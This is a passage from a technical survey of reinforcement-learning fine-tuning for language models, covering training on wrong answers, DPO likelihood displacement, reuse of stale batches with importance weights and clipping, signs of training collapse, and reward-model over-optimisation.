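| Policy gradient with rewards of ±1 (Reinforce) | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Together, importance weights and clipping improved the likelihood loss by 3.8 and 1.7 points, and GRPO scored only 0.2 and 0.8 points higher than this improved version. Both changes mattered, since importance weights without clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

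RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down and fell behind. Its *entropy*, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, had dropped quickly, so it explored less. Raising only the upper clipping limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, preserved more variety and improved its later results. So a method can get some of the benefit of training on wrong answers without using them.

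Wrong answers did the most harm on prompts where every sample was wrong. With rewards of ±1 and no baseline, Reinforce lowers the probability of all these answers and has no correct one to make more likely. Removing such prompts improved Reinforce more than any other change, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO works mainly because these prompts don't contribute to its update. That cannot be the whole explanation, because subtracting each prompt's mean reward also cancels the signal from all-wrong prompts but did not raise the reward.

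Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) made a stronger case for learning from wrong answers in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained one copy of a model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones. They then measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct answers improved pass@1 but lowered pass@k for $k$ above 8. Training on wrong answers improved pass@k across the range up to $k = 256$ and often matched PPO and GRPO.

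The difference comes from the gradients. Raising the probability of a token from a correct answer lowers the probability of every alternative, including tokens that lead to other correct solutions. Lowering the probability of a token from a wrong answer spreads the lost probability over the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. This works well if the model's next most likely token is usually a good one.

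Later work supports that condition. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training only on wrong answers works where the model is already strong, while training only on correct ones did better on logic tasks where the model was weak. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training on either kind alone damages reasoning, and that training on wrong answers alone works only for certain models.

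Pass@k matters more in a growing-batch loop than in a deployed model. A Grow step that samples 32 answers per prompt needs at least one of them to be good, so a loss that improves pass@1 but lowers pass@32 means fewer solved prompts in the next batch. However, most of this evidence comes from training on fresh samples, and lowering an answer's probability is riskier on stale data.

Wrong answers also differ in value. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near-misses teach a model much more than random errors, and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions. *NFT* (2025) brings wrong answers into a supervised loss. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, its policy is a mixture:

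$$\pi = p\,\pi^{+} + (1-p)\,\pi^{-}$$

Here $\pi^+$ is the distribution of its correct answers and $\pi^-$ is the distribution of its wrong ones. Since $\pi$ is known and $p$ can be estimated from the samples, fitting $\pi^-$ to the wrong answers also determines $\pi^+$, the target policy for training.

### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Whether it is harmful depends on where the lost probability goes.

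A small example shows how training can make the preferred response less likely. A language model's last layer scores each token by multiplying the token's vector with a vector $h$ that represents the text so far. Suppose the token vectors are $(-1, 0)$ for "No", $(-1.5, 1)$ for "Never" and $(1, 0)$ for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction of the difference between their vectors, $(0.5, -1)$. Adding this difference to $h$ changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. If the probabilities start at 80%, 5% and 15%, they end at 65%, 1% and 33%. The gap between the scores of "No" and "Never" has widened, which lowers the loss, but "No" has become less likely and "Yes" more likely.

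The same thing happened in real models. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability. Displacement can also be harmless, as when training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved most of the probability of "Yes" to variants such as "yes".

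In one test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Each training pair consisted of two answers sampled from the model for the same request. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training kept making some refusals less likely in order to separate them from others. It is easy to make this mistake in iterative DPO, because even the best and worst of 16 answers can be nearly the same.

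A growing-batch loop can avoid the fall, although some accounts treat it as unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that, for answers drawn from the reference model, the average change in log-probability is $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. This forces down the log-probability of the preferred answers only if they follow the reference distribution, as they roughly do after the model is fine-tuned on them. In a growing-batch loop, the preferred answers can be the best of 16 samples, which do not follow that distribution.

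DPO also tends to make models worse at maths and reasoning, according to work summarised in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026). Only a few answers to a maths problem are correct, so displaced probability is likely to land on a wrong one.

There are several remedies:

- **Add a likelihood term.** Adding $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ to the DPO loss directly supports the preferred answer. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop. It does not prevent every side effect, though. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that such a term largely stops preferred answers from losing probability, while performance on some other tasks still declines.
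- **Remove pairs that are too similar.** Razin and colleagues score similarity as $\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$, where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the two answers. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised refusals more than the likelihood term did. Simple edit distance did not identify the harmful pairs.
- **Change the penalty.** SquaredPO, from Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, multiplies $\beta$ for each answer by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, so the restraint grows as the answer becomes less likely.

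Removing similar pairs discards useful training data if near-misses are the most instructive wrong answers. For maths and code, keeping these pairs and adding a likelihood term to the loss seems the better first choice. For refusals, two similar answers are usually equally acceptable, so removing the pair loses little.

Pipano and colleagues also show that the problem grows with repeated training on fixed data. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. SquaredPO's win rate stayed near 51% throughout, so it avoided this decline but barely improved on the starting model.

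The validation loss does not reliably show how far a model has drifted from the reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) reports pairs of runs whose validation losses differed by at most 0.005 nats, but whose KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about 3 to 4, and in another setting by a factor of 10. The average log-probability of preferred answers and the KL divergence are worth logging after every epoch. Reading new samples is also necessary, because neither number shows which answers gained the probability that others lost.

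### Matching the loss to the run

The type of reward narrows the choice of loss. With a pass-or-fail checker, clipped likelihood on correct answers is a strong and simple starting point. If the outputs lose variety or pass@k falls, the natural next step is to use signed advantages and drop prompts whose answers are all wrong. A reward model trained on comparisons suits DPO or signed advantages, because both only compare answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N likelihood does the same and is safer when the low scores are unreliable. Reward weighting suits calibrated scores, or noisy ratings whose errors average out. For noisy pairwise labels, soft targets are a better choice than repeated rounds of hard ones.

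The losses also differ in how much compute they need. For 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each, best-of-N likelihood trains on 20,000 answers, DPO on 40,000, and reward weighting or signed advantages on all 320,000. DPO also needs the reference model's log-probabilities, but one pass can compute these for the whole run because the reference model and the stored answers are fixed. Signed advantages with clipping need the behaviour policy's log-probabilities, and saving these during generation takes the least compute.

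The likelihood loss is the best suited to long reuse of a batch, and it also earned the highest reward in the ReST experiments. It can overfit, but it always trains the model towards answers that passed the filter. DPO needs either a short schedule of one or two epochs or one of the remedies above. Clipped policy-gradient losses can be used for several updates on the same batch, but the batch provides less training signal as more answers reach their clipping limits.

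Trying many variants of DPO is probably a poor use of the budget. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of DPO, using five random seeds for each, and none was significantly better than the original on school maths. With so few seeds, the test could miss real gains of a few points. One variant scored 4.1 points higher than the original, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Model size made a bigger difference. SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over an answer's length, scored 10 points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 2 points above it at 7 billion. A loss chosen in a small pilot therefore needs a second test at the final model's size.

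## How long one batch can be reused

Generating and scoring a batch takes a lot of compute, and taking more gradient steps on each batch can reduce the number of batches needed. But each step also moves the policy further from the behaviour policy that generated the answers. The batch may lack answers that a better policy would give, and the answers it does contain occur at rates that no longer match the current policy.

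Data can also be old without being repetitive. One run might work through 30,000 prompts once, 32 at a time, so that the last prompts are over 900 updates old when they are used. Another might train repeatedly on the same few answers. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, measured the difference after finding that a faulty data queue had supplied the same 48 answers for the first 33 updates instead of new ones for each update. In all four runs with this fault, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with capped importance weights fell to zero reward after update 50, when the repetition had already ended. With a repaired queue, which supplied different answers of the same age for each update, the reward reached 0.70 in both runs, so the repetition caused the collapse.

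### What the batch leaves out

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by its worst case:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the behaviour policy, which in their analysis is the reference model, and $\pi$ is the policy that training should reach. *Global* coverage means that $C$ stays below some limit for every possible policy, including one that always gives the behaviour policy's rarest answer. *Local* coverage requires this only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model.

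Suppose the behaviour policy gives an answer once in 10,000 samples. A policy that always gives that answer has a ratio of 10,000. A policy within 1 nat of the behaviour policy can give it at most 16% of the time, a ratio of about 1,600. Within 0.1 nats, the maximum is 2.3% and the ratio is about 230. Staying close to the behaviour policy therefore reduces the coverage that training needs, but a set of 32 samples still contains the answer only 0.3% of the time.

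Song and colleagues prove that DPO on fixed pairs needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the best policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF methods that sample during training. The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the pairs, so an answer outside them can gain probability without affecting the loss. A KL penalty would discourage this, but the divergence from the policy to the reference model is an average over the policy's current answers, so it cannot be measured directly from stored ones.

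The proposed remedy, HyPO, trains on stored pairs with DPO and draws fresh answers only to estimate the KL penalty. On a summarisation task, it achieved a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and diverged less from the reference model. These fresh answers need no scores, so even a loop that rarely regenerates its batch can draw a few hundred to check for drift.

These theorems describe the worst case. Song and colleagues also show that a network's shared parameters can let DPO raise the probability of good answers missing from the data. Without that sharing, DPO can mistakenly raise the probability of bad answers.

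### Importance weights and the length of an answer

For answers that are in the batch, importance weights can in principle cancel the effect of age. The weight of a whole answer is the product of its token ratios:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Averages with these weights are correct for the current policy, but a few answers can end up with most of the total weight. The *effective sample size* measures this:

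$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the effective sample size falls to 1.25, so the three low-weight answers contribute little.

A simple model shows how quickly long answers use up a batch. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. Its mean must be $-s^2/2$, because the average weight under the behaviour policy is always 1. The logarithm of the whole weight then has variance $Ts^2$, the average of $w^2$ is $e^{Ts^2}$, and the effective share of a large batch is

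$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx e^{-Ts^2}$$

| Standard deviation per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 82% | 45% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 29% | 0.7% | Near 0 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.7% | Near 0 | Near 0 |

When the drift per token is 0.05, a typical token has become about 5% more or less likely, which nobody would notice in the text. Yet 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each are then worth only 287 fresh ones, and at a drift of 0.1 they are worth about 7. Doubling the drift per token lowers this number as much as making the answers four times as long.

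In practice, importance ratios vary across tokens, because most tokens are nearly certain and their probabilities hardly change, while the probabilities of a few tokens at branching points change a lot. The measured effective sample size can also be too high, because the answers that deserve the largest weights are the ones the behaviour policy almost never gave, and the calculation cannot count answers missing from the batch. Importance weights therefore do not solve the coverage problem.

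### What each correction gives up

PPO and GRPO avoid the full product by giving each token only its own ratio. This keeps the noise down, but it corrects only the choice of the token and ignores whether the current policy would ever have written the text before it. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Seeds*, bound the resulting bias at token $t$ by

$$G_t \sqrt{2 \sum_{j<t} K_j}$$

where $G_t$ is the largest expected gradient at that position and $K_j$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies at token $j$. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.05, the bound is $0.5\,G_t$ at token 100 and $1.1\,G_t$ at token 500. The later part of a long answer can therefore get a badly wrong update even if every single ratio looks harmless.

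Clipping adds its own bias, because a token whose ratio has passed the limit no longer contributes a gradient that would push it further. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, examined 90 million tokens from a run on old data. The tokens whose ratios had moved furthest from 1 also had the highest entropy, meaning the model had the most alternatives at those points. The tokens clipped most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which often start a new step of reasoning, so a tight limit makes training safer but also discards some of its most useful signal.

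A milder option is to cap large weights, for instance at 2. Tokens that have become much more likely then still contribute to the gradient, but less than they should.

GSPO, a sequence-level variant of GRPO, replaces the token ratios with a single one for the whole answer. As Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, set it out, this is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

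$$s(y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{1/T}$$

Averaging the ratio over the answer's length makes it very stable but removes most of the correction. A 500-token answer that has become 148 times less likely has a full weight of 0.007, but the geometric mean over its tokens is 0.99. GSPO's clipping limits therefore have to be much narrower than the usual 0.2 to have any effect.

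In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these corrections on an 8-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks.

| Correction | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Token ratios without clipping | 48.1% |
| Token ratios with symmetric clipping (GRPO) | 49.1% |
| Token ratios with a higher upper limit (DAPO) | 51.2% |
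| Geometric mean with clipping (GSPO) | 52.4% |
| Capped token ratios (CISPO) | 54.4% |
| Selective importance sampling with DAPO's clipping | 55.1% |

The last row is Li and colleagues' own method. It accepts each stored token at random, with a probability proportional to its ratio. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their usual ratio. Li and colleagues prove that the accepted tokens follow the current policy, but the accepted and rejected tokens together are not fully corrected. If the behaviour policy splits evenly between two tokens and the current policy favours one by 75 to 25, the method weights them 60 to 40. It is better described as a partial correction that reduces noise, and its results suggest that this is a good compromise.

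The ranking depends on how old the data is. CISPO came second in this comparison, but Zheng and colleagues found that it broke down early in training on a 3-billion-parameter model when the data was 256 updates old. GSPO stayed stable in the same setting but lost accuracy.

### Why likelihood training fails more gently

Training on the likelihood of kept answers is stable without importance weights, because the batch sets a fixed target and the gradient shrinks as the model approaches it. Too many steps on the same batch cause overfitting, but they don't push the model further and further from that target.

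Lowering an answer's probability has no such end point. If each answer has its own logit, the gradient of $\log \pi(y)$ with respect to that logit is $1-\pi(y)$. This gradient shrinks to 0 as training raises the answer's probability towards 1, but grows towards its maximum of 1 as training lowers the probability towards 0. An unweighted loss therefore pushes hardest against answers that the policy already rarely gives.

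A correct importance weight would prevent this. If an answer's probability has fallen from 50% to 1%, its weight is 0.02 and the push nearly vanishes. Token-level ratios can fail to prevent it, a problem that *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) traces in detail. Suppose one token in a bad answer has become 10,000 times less likely, and a later token has a ratio of 0.9. The policy now almost never reaches that later token, so its weight should be at most 0.00009, but GRPO gives it a weight of 0.9.

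Tian and colleagues tested this explanation by removing different parts of such answers from the loss. Removing only the tokens with tiny ratios did not prevent collapse, but removing the tokens after the first such token did. Their method, μ-GRPO, simply drops the whole answer if it has a negative advantage and the ratio of any of its tokens has fallen below the threshold.

Fixed weights also help in other kinds of model. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) concerns diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in stages instead of writing it from left to right. The method's weights come from comparing a fixed target distribution with the behaviour policy, so they do not change as the policy trains. Training stayed largely stable over 24 updates on the same batch.

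### How many updates the experiments reached

Zheng and colleagues trained on data that was at least 256 updates old, using each answer only once. They compared GRPO with their own method, M2PO, which drops the most extreme tokens until the average squared log-ratio falls below 0.04. The scores are averages over eight maths benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
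|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

Training on old data lowered GRPO's scores by between 2.6 and 10.6 points, and much of that loss came from clipping. Without clipping, training on the same data at first did much better than clipped GRPO, sometimes as well as training on fresh data, but then collapsed. M2PO kept most of the early gain without the collapse. On Qwen3-1.7B, M2PO on old data beat GRPO on fresh data by 3.6 points, so M2PO is probably a better method in general, and its scores do not prove that the age of the data is harmless. A fairer test would compare M2PO on old data with M2PO on fresh data.

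Tian and colleagues went further with μ-GRPO, making 1,024 updates per batch. Their runs lasted 4,096 updates, so μ-GRPO generated only four batches, compared with 1,024 for standard GRPO at 4 updates per batch. With so few batches, μ-GRPO is effectively a growing-batch method, though it isn't called one.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates | GRPO, 1,024 updates | M2PO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
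|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% (22.7 h) | 18.3% (19.3 h) | 21.4% (21.3 h) | 22.9% (18.6 h) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% (23.7 h) | 41.8% (17.9 h) | 46.8% (20.2 h) | 48.0% (18.1 h) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% (20.5 h) | 25.5% (13.3 h) | 28.1% (24.2 h) | 29.7% (12.4 h) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% (58.2 h) | 41.2% (23.6 h) | 50.1% (49.7 h) | 48.2% (25.9 h) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% (61.9 h) | 60.2% (54.5 h) | 67.8% (68.3 h) | 68.6% (51.3 h) |

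Cutting the number of batches from 1,024 to four gave an average speed-up of only 1.53 times, because both schedules generate the same number of answers and use each one once. The time saved comes from switching less often between generating and training, and from having more memory free while generating. On a programming task, μ-GRPO scored 38.6% in less than half the time GRPO took to score 39.3%.

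They also varied how often they regenerated the batch. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, eight batches of 512 updates gave 47.3% and four batches of 1,024 gave 48.0%. Two batches gave 46.1%, and a single batch from the original model gave 45.7%. The first few refreshes therefore helped, but on this task there was little to gain from using more than four batches.

Both studies report scores from the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks themselves. This inflates every method's scores and can hide a collapse late in training.

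Other results are much less encouraging. When Li and colleagues raised the number of updates per batch from 4 to 8 to 16 on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on two competition maths tests fell for GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. Selective importance sampling improved each method at each number of updates but did not stop the decline.

In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) saw plain GRPO collapse even sooner. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, refreshing the behaviour policy every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Stability depended on the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate, so doubling the interval called for halving the learning rate. Runs with a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less were stable, and runs at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed.

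Lowering the learning rate may only postpone the collapse. With a refresh every 32 updates, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ led to collapse at update 32, and $10^{-7}$ led to collapse at update 320. These times are approximate because the experiment recorded a collapse only when the behaviour policy changed. At $8 \times 10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. A pilot run much shorter than the real one can therefore miss a later collapse.

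The threshold does not carry over to other set-ups. In Pan's experiments, GRPO without correction for old data did not collapse over 100 updates with a refresh every 64, even though the product was 40 times the value at which the Llama runs collapsed. With a refresh every 96 updates, its accuracy on school maths fell to between 10% and 28%, while capped importance weights kept it at 76% to 79%. The number of updates is a poor measure of drift because learning rate, batch size and loss all change how far one update moves the policy. A safe number of updates between refreshes has to be found with a small sweep on the model and task at hand.

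### Generating and training at the same time

Old data is unavoidable if generation and training run in parallel on separate processors, which is called asynchronous training. *Asynchronous RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues, proposed it for training on human preferences. Of the methods they tried, DPO on newly generated pairs was the most robust to older samples, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster than by alternating generation and training as usual, with no loss in final quality.

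Later systems can train on older data. Tian and colleagues ran μ-GRPO asynchronously with data up to 1,024 updates old, and it reached 47.7% in 17.4 hours. Asynchronous GRPO with data up to 4 updates old reached 47.9% in 22.3 hours. Its training processors spent 24% of their time waiting for samples, compared with 0.6% for μ-GRPO.

Delay still slows learning if nothing corrects for it. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned more slowly at first as the permitted age of its training answers rose, most clearly at 8 updates. They split an answer's age into updates made while the model writes it and updates made while it waits in a queue. Waiting has no benefit once the queue is long enough to keep the trainer busy, so their method discards surplus answers. It matched ordinary synchronous training with 47% less GPU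 time.

The method also checks how much the policy's probabilities for an answer's text have changed. Discarding answers by age alone would tend to remove long ones, which take more time to write and often belong to harder problems.

### Reusing only part of an answer

A stored answer can also serve as a starting point. Yang and colleagues cut off old answers partway and let the current policy finish them, so the new part is always fresh. Starting from old answers can help because training narrows the range of partial solutions that a policy reaches. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 48.3% to 51.2%, but each step took 10–20% longer. The old text was more useful as context than as something to train on. On a programming benchmark, training only on the new part gave 52.2%, compared with 50.2% for training on both parts and 48.6% for ordinary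 training.

When a larger model acts as a teacher, even more of the old text can be reused. In Yang, Li and colleagues' *REVO* (2026), the student picks a new next token at each position of a stored answer, and the teacher scores it immediately. With 50 rounds of generation, this method matched or outperformed the standard method with 200. Most reward models score only complete answers, so this method cannot be used directly in a preference-training loop.

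### What carries over to human preferences

Nearly all of these experiments used maths or code with an automatic checker. The arithmetic of importance weights is the same for chat, because it depends only on the two policies. It is more favourable there, because chat answers are usually shorter than long chains of reasoning.

The numbers of updates are less likely to carry over to preference training. With a checker, a prompt that the model has mastered produces no update, because every answer gets the same score. A reward model nearly always gives the answers slightly different scores. GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 produce the same advantages as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. In both cases, training lowers the probability of the two lowest-scoring answers, even if all four are good. Updates that lower an answer's probability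 become dangerous on old data, and a preference-training run contains more of them.

More updates on one batch also fit the policy more closely to the batch's scoring errors, whether or not the reward model is still accurate for the new policy. The usual test score would reveal this damage if it came from a checker, but a reward model's score may keep rising despite it.

Likelihood training has the best record with batch reuse, since human raters still preferred the ReST translations after very long training on a single batch. For a signed loss such as GRPO's, the 4 to 16 updates per batch common in maths training seem a sensible starting point. More updates are justified only if people, or a scorer not used in training, still prefer the new answers.

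### Signs of a spent batch

Several measurements show whether a batch is still useful for training. All but the last two can be calculated from probabilities that training already computes, as long as the system saved the behaviour policy's probabilities during generation.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size of whole-answer weights falls | A few answers dominate any full correction | Lower the learning rate or generate a new batch |
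| Clipped share rises | More of the batch no longer contributes | Generate a new batch, or widen the limits and drop bad answers that the policy has left |
| Average ratio on below-average answers drops well below 1 | Training keeps pushing down answers that have become rare | Drop those answers from the loss |
| Entropy falls quickly | The next batch will have less variety | Stop early, or raise the upper clipping limit |
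| Gradient norm jumps | Training is becoming unstable | Stop and return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Reward on new answers to held-out prompts stops rising | The batch has little left to teach | Generate a new batch from the best checkpoint |
| That reward falls | Training has gone too far | Return to the best checkpoint, then generate |

These values are better compared with the start of the same run than with a universal limit, because a small share can still be far above normal. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues on a 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped an average of 0.05% of tokens on fresh data and 1.22%, more than 20 times as much, on data 256 updates old. *BAPO* (2025) also reports more clipping, faster loss of entropy and less stable training as the data ages.

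The clipped share can also stay low after most of the effective sample has been lost. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.05, only about one token in 8,000 has a ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, yet 500-token answers have already lost 71% of their effective sample. This loss matters most for methods that use the full weight, but it also shows that token-level ratios leave out a large change in how likely the text before each token is.

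A clipped share of exactly zero usually points to a fault in the set-up. Pan found it in all 21 of his baseline runs with delayed data. The training library recomputed the "old" probabilities with the current policy just before each update, so every ratio was 1 and clipping never took effect, even though the policy had drifted by 7 to 9 nats per token from the one that generated the answers. The ratio must use the probabilities recorded during generation. Pan also recommends logging which batch each update used, because the age of the data alone would not have revealed the 48 repeated answers.

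Average log-ratios can be misleading in a similar way. If one token's log-ratio is +0.5 and another's is −0.5, the average is zero even though both tokens' probabilities have changed considerably. Zheng and colleagues therefore average the squared log-ratios, which gives 0.25 in this example.

Some signs of collapse appear too late to help. In their experiments, Song and colleagues measured how closely each gradient's direction matched the previous one's. Near the boundary between stable and unstable settings, this measure looked normal until shortly before the reward fell. Gradient norms have the same weakness. Li and colleagues, who developed selective importance sampling, saw them jump about 100-fold in a run whose accuracy also collapsed. Saving checkpoints often is therefore as important as monitoring these metrics.

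For likelihood training, ratios and clipping matter much less, and overfitting is the main risk. The clearest sign of it is a growing gap between the model's loss on the kept answers and its loss on similar held-out answers. Sampling new answers to held-out prompts then shows whether the extra steps have harmed quality or variety. The average reward of the stored answers can't be used to detect these problems because it doesn't change during training.

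## Keeping the reward model accurate as the model changes

During training, the policy moves away from both the batch it learns from and the data used to train the reward model. Annotators compared answers from an earlier policy, and the reward model learned to rank answers like those. After a few rounds, it is scoring kinds of answers that no annotator compared, and the filter keeps the ones it scores highest. This leads to over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true human preference stalls or falls, as probably happened in the ReST experiments.

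### How selection collects errors

Suppose the true quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, and the filter keeps the top 1% by score. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept answers have an average score of $2.67\sqrt{1+s^2}$ and an average quality of $2.67/\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

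| Size of error, $s$ | Pairs ranked correctly | Average score of kept answers | Average true quality | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 2.98 | 2.38 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 65% | 5.96 | 1.19 | 4.77 |

The reward model's errors average zero over all answers, but not over those the filter keeps. When the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, half of the apparent gain comes from these errors. The least accurate reward model in the table also gives the highest score.

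The same reward model ranks answers less accurately in a second round. Among the kept answers in the third row, it ranks only about 59% of pairs correctly, because their scores are so close together that its errors determine the order in most comparisons.

In this example, stricter selection still never lowers quality, but it can if the errors are rare and large. A reward model might, for instance, score 99.5% of answers correctly but add 5 points to the other 0.5%, whatever their quality.

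| Share kept | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Top 5% | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Top 1% | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| Top 0.5% | 5.0 | 0.3 |

This reward model would look excellent on an ordinary test set, since it makes a mistake on only one answer in 200.

### The over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall. Because human labels would have cost too much, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons for training and testing smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold model's score for the policy.

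With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$ as the distance from the initial policy, the gold score followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-N would peak at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

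Several of their other findings matter for a growing-batch loop:

- Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.
- A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.
- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement. A safe distance measured for one method therefore says little about another.
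- A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

They also worked out what retraining the reward model between rounds should achieve. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

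The gain from $k$ rounds over a single round is $\beta d \log k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Retraining does not change the $\alpha$ term, which includes the ordinary noise in the first table. The paper predicted this gain but did not test it.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Dropping the separate reward model therefore does not avoid overoptimization. Correcting for answer length did not avoid it either, and may have made it worse.

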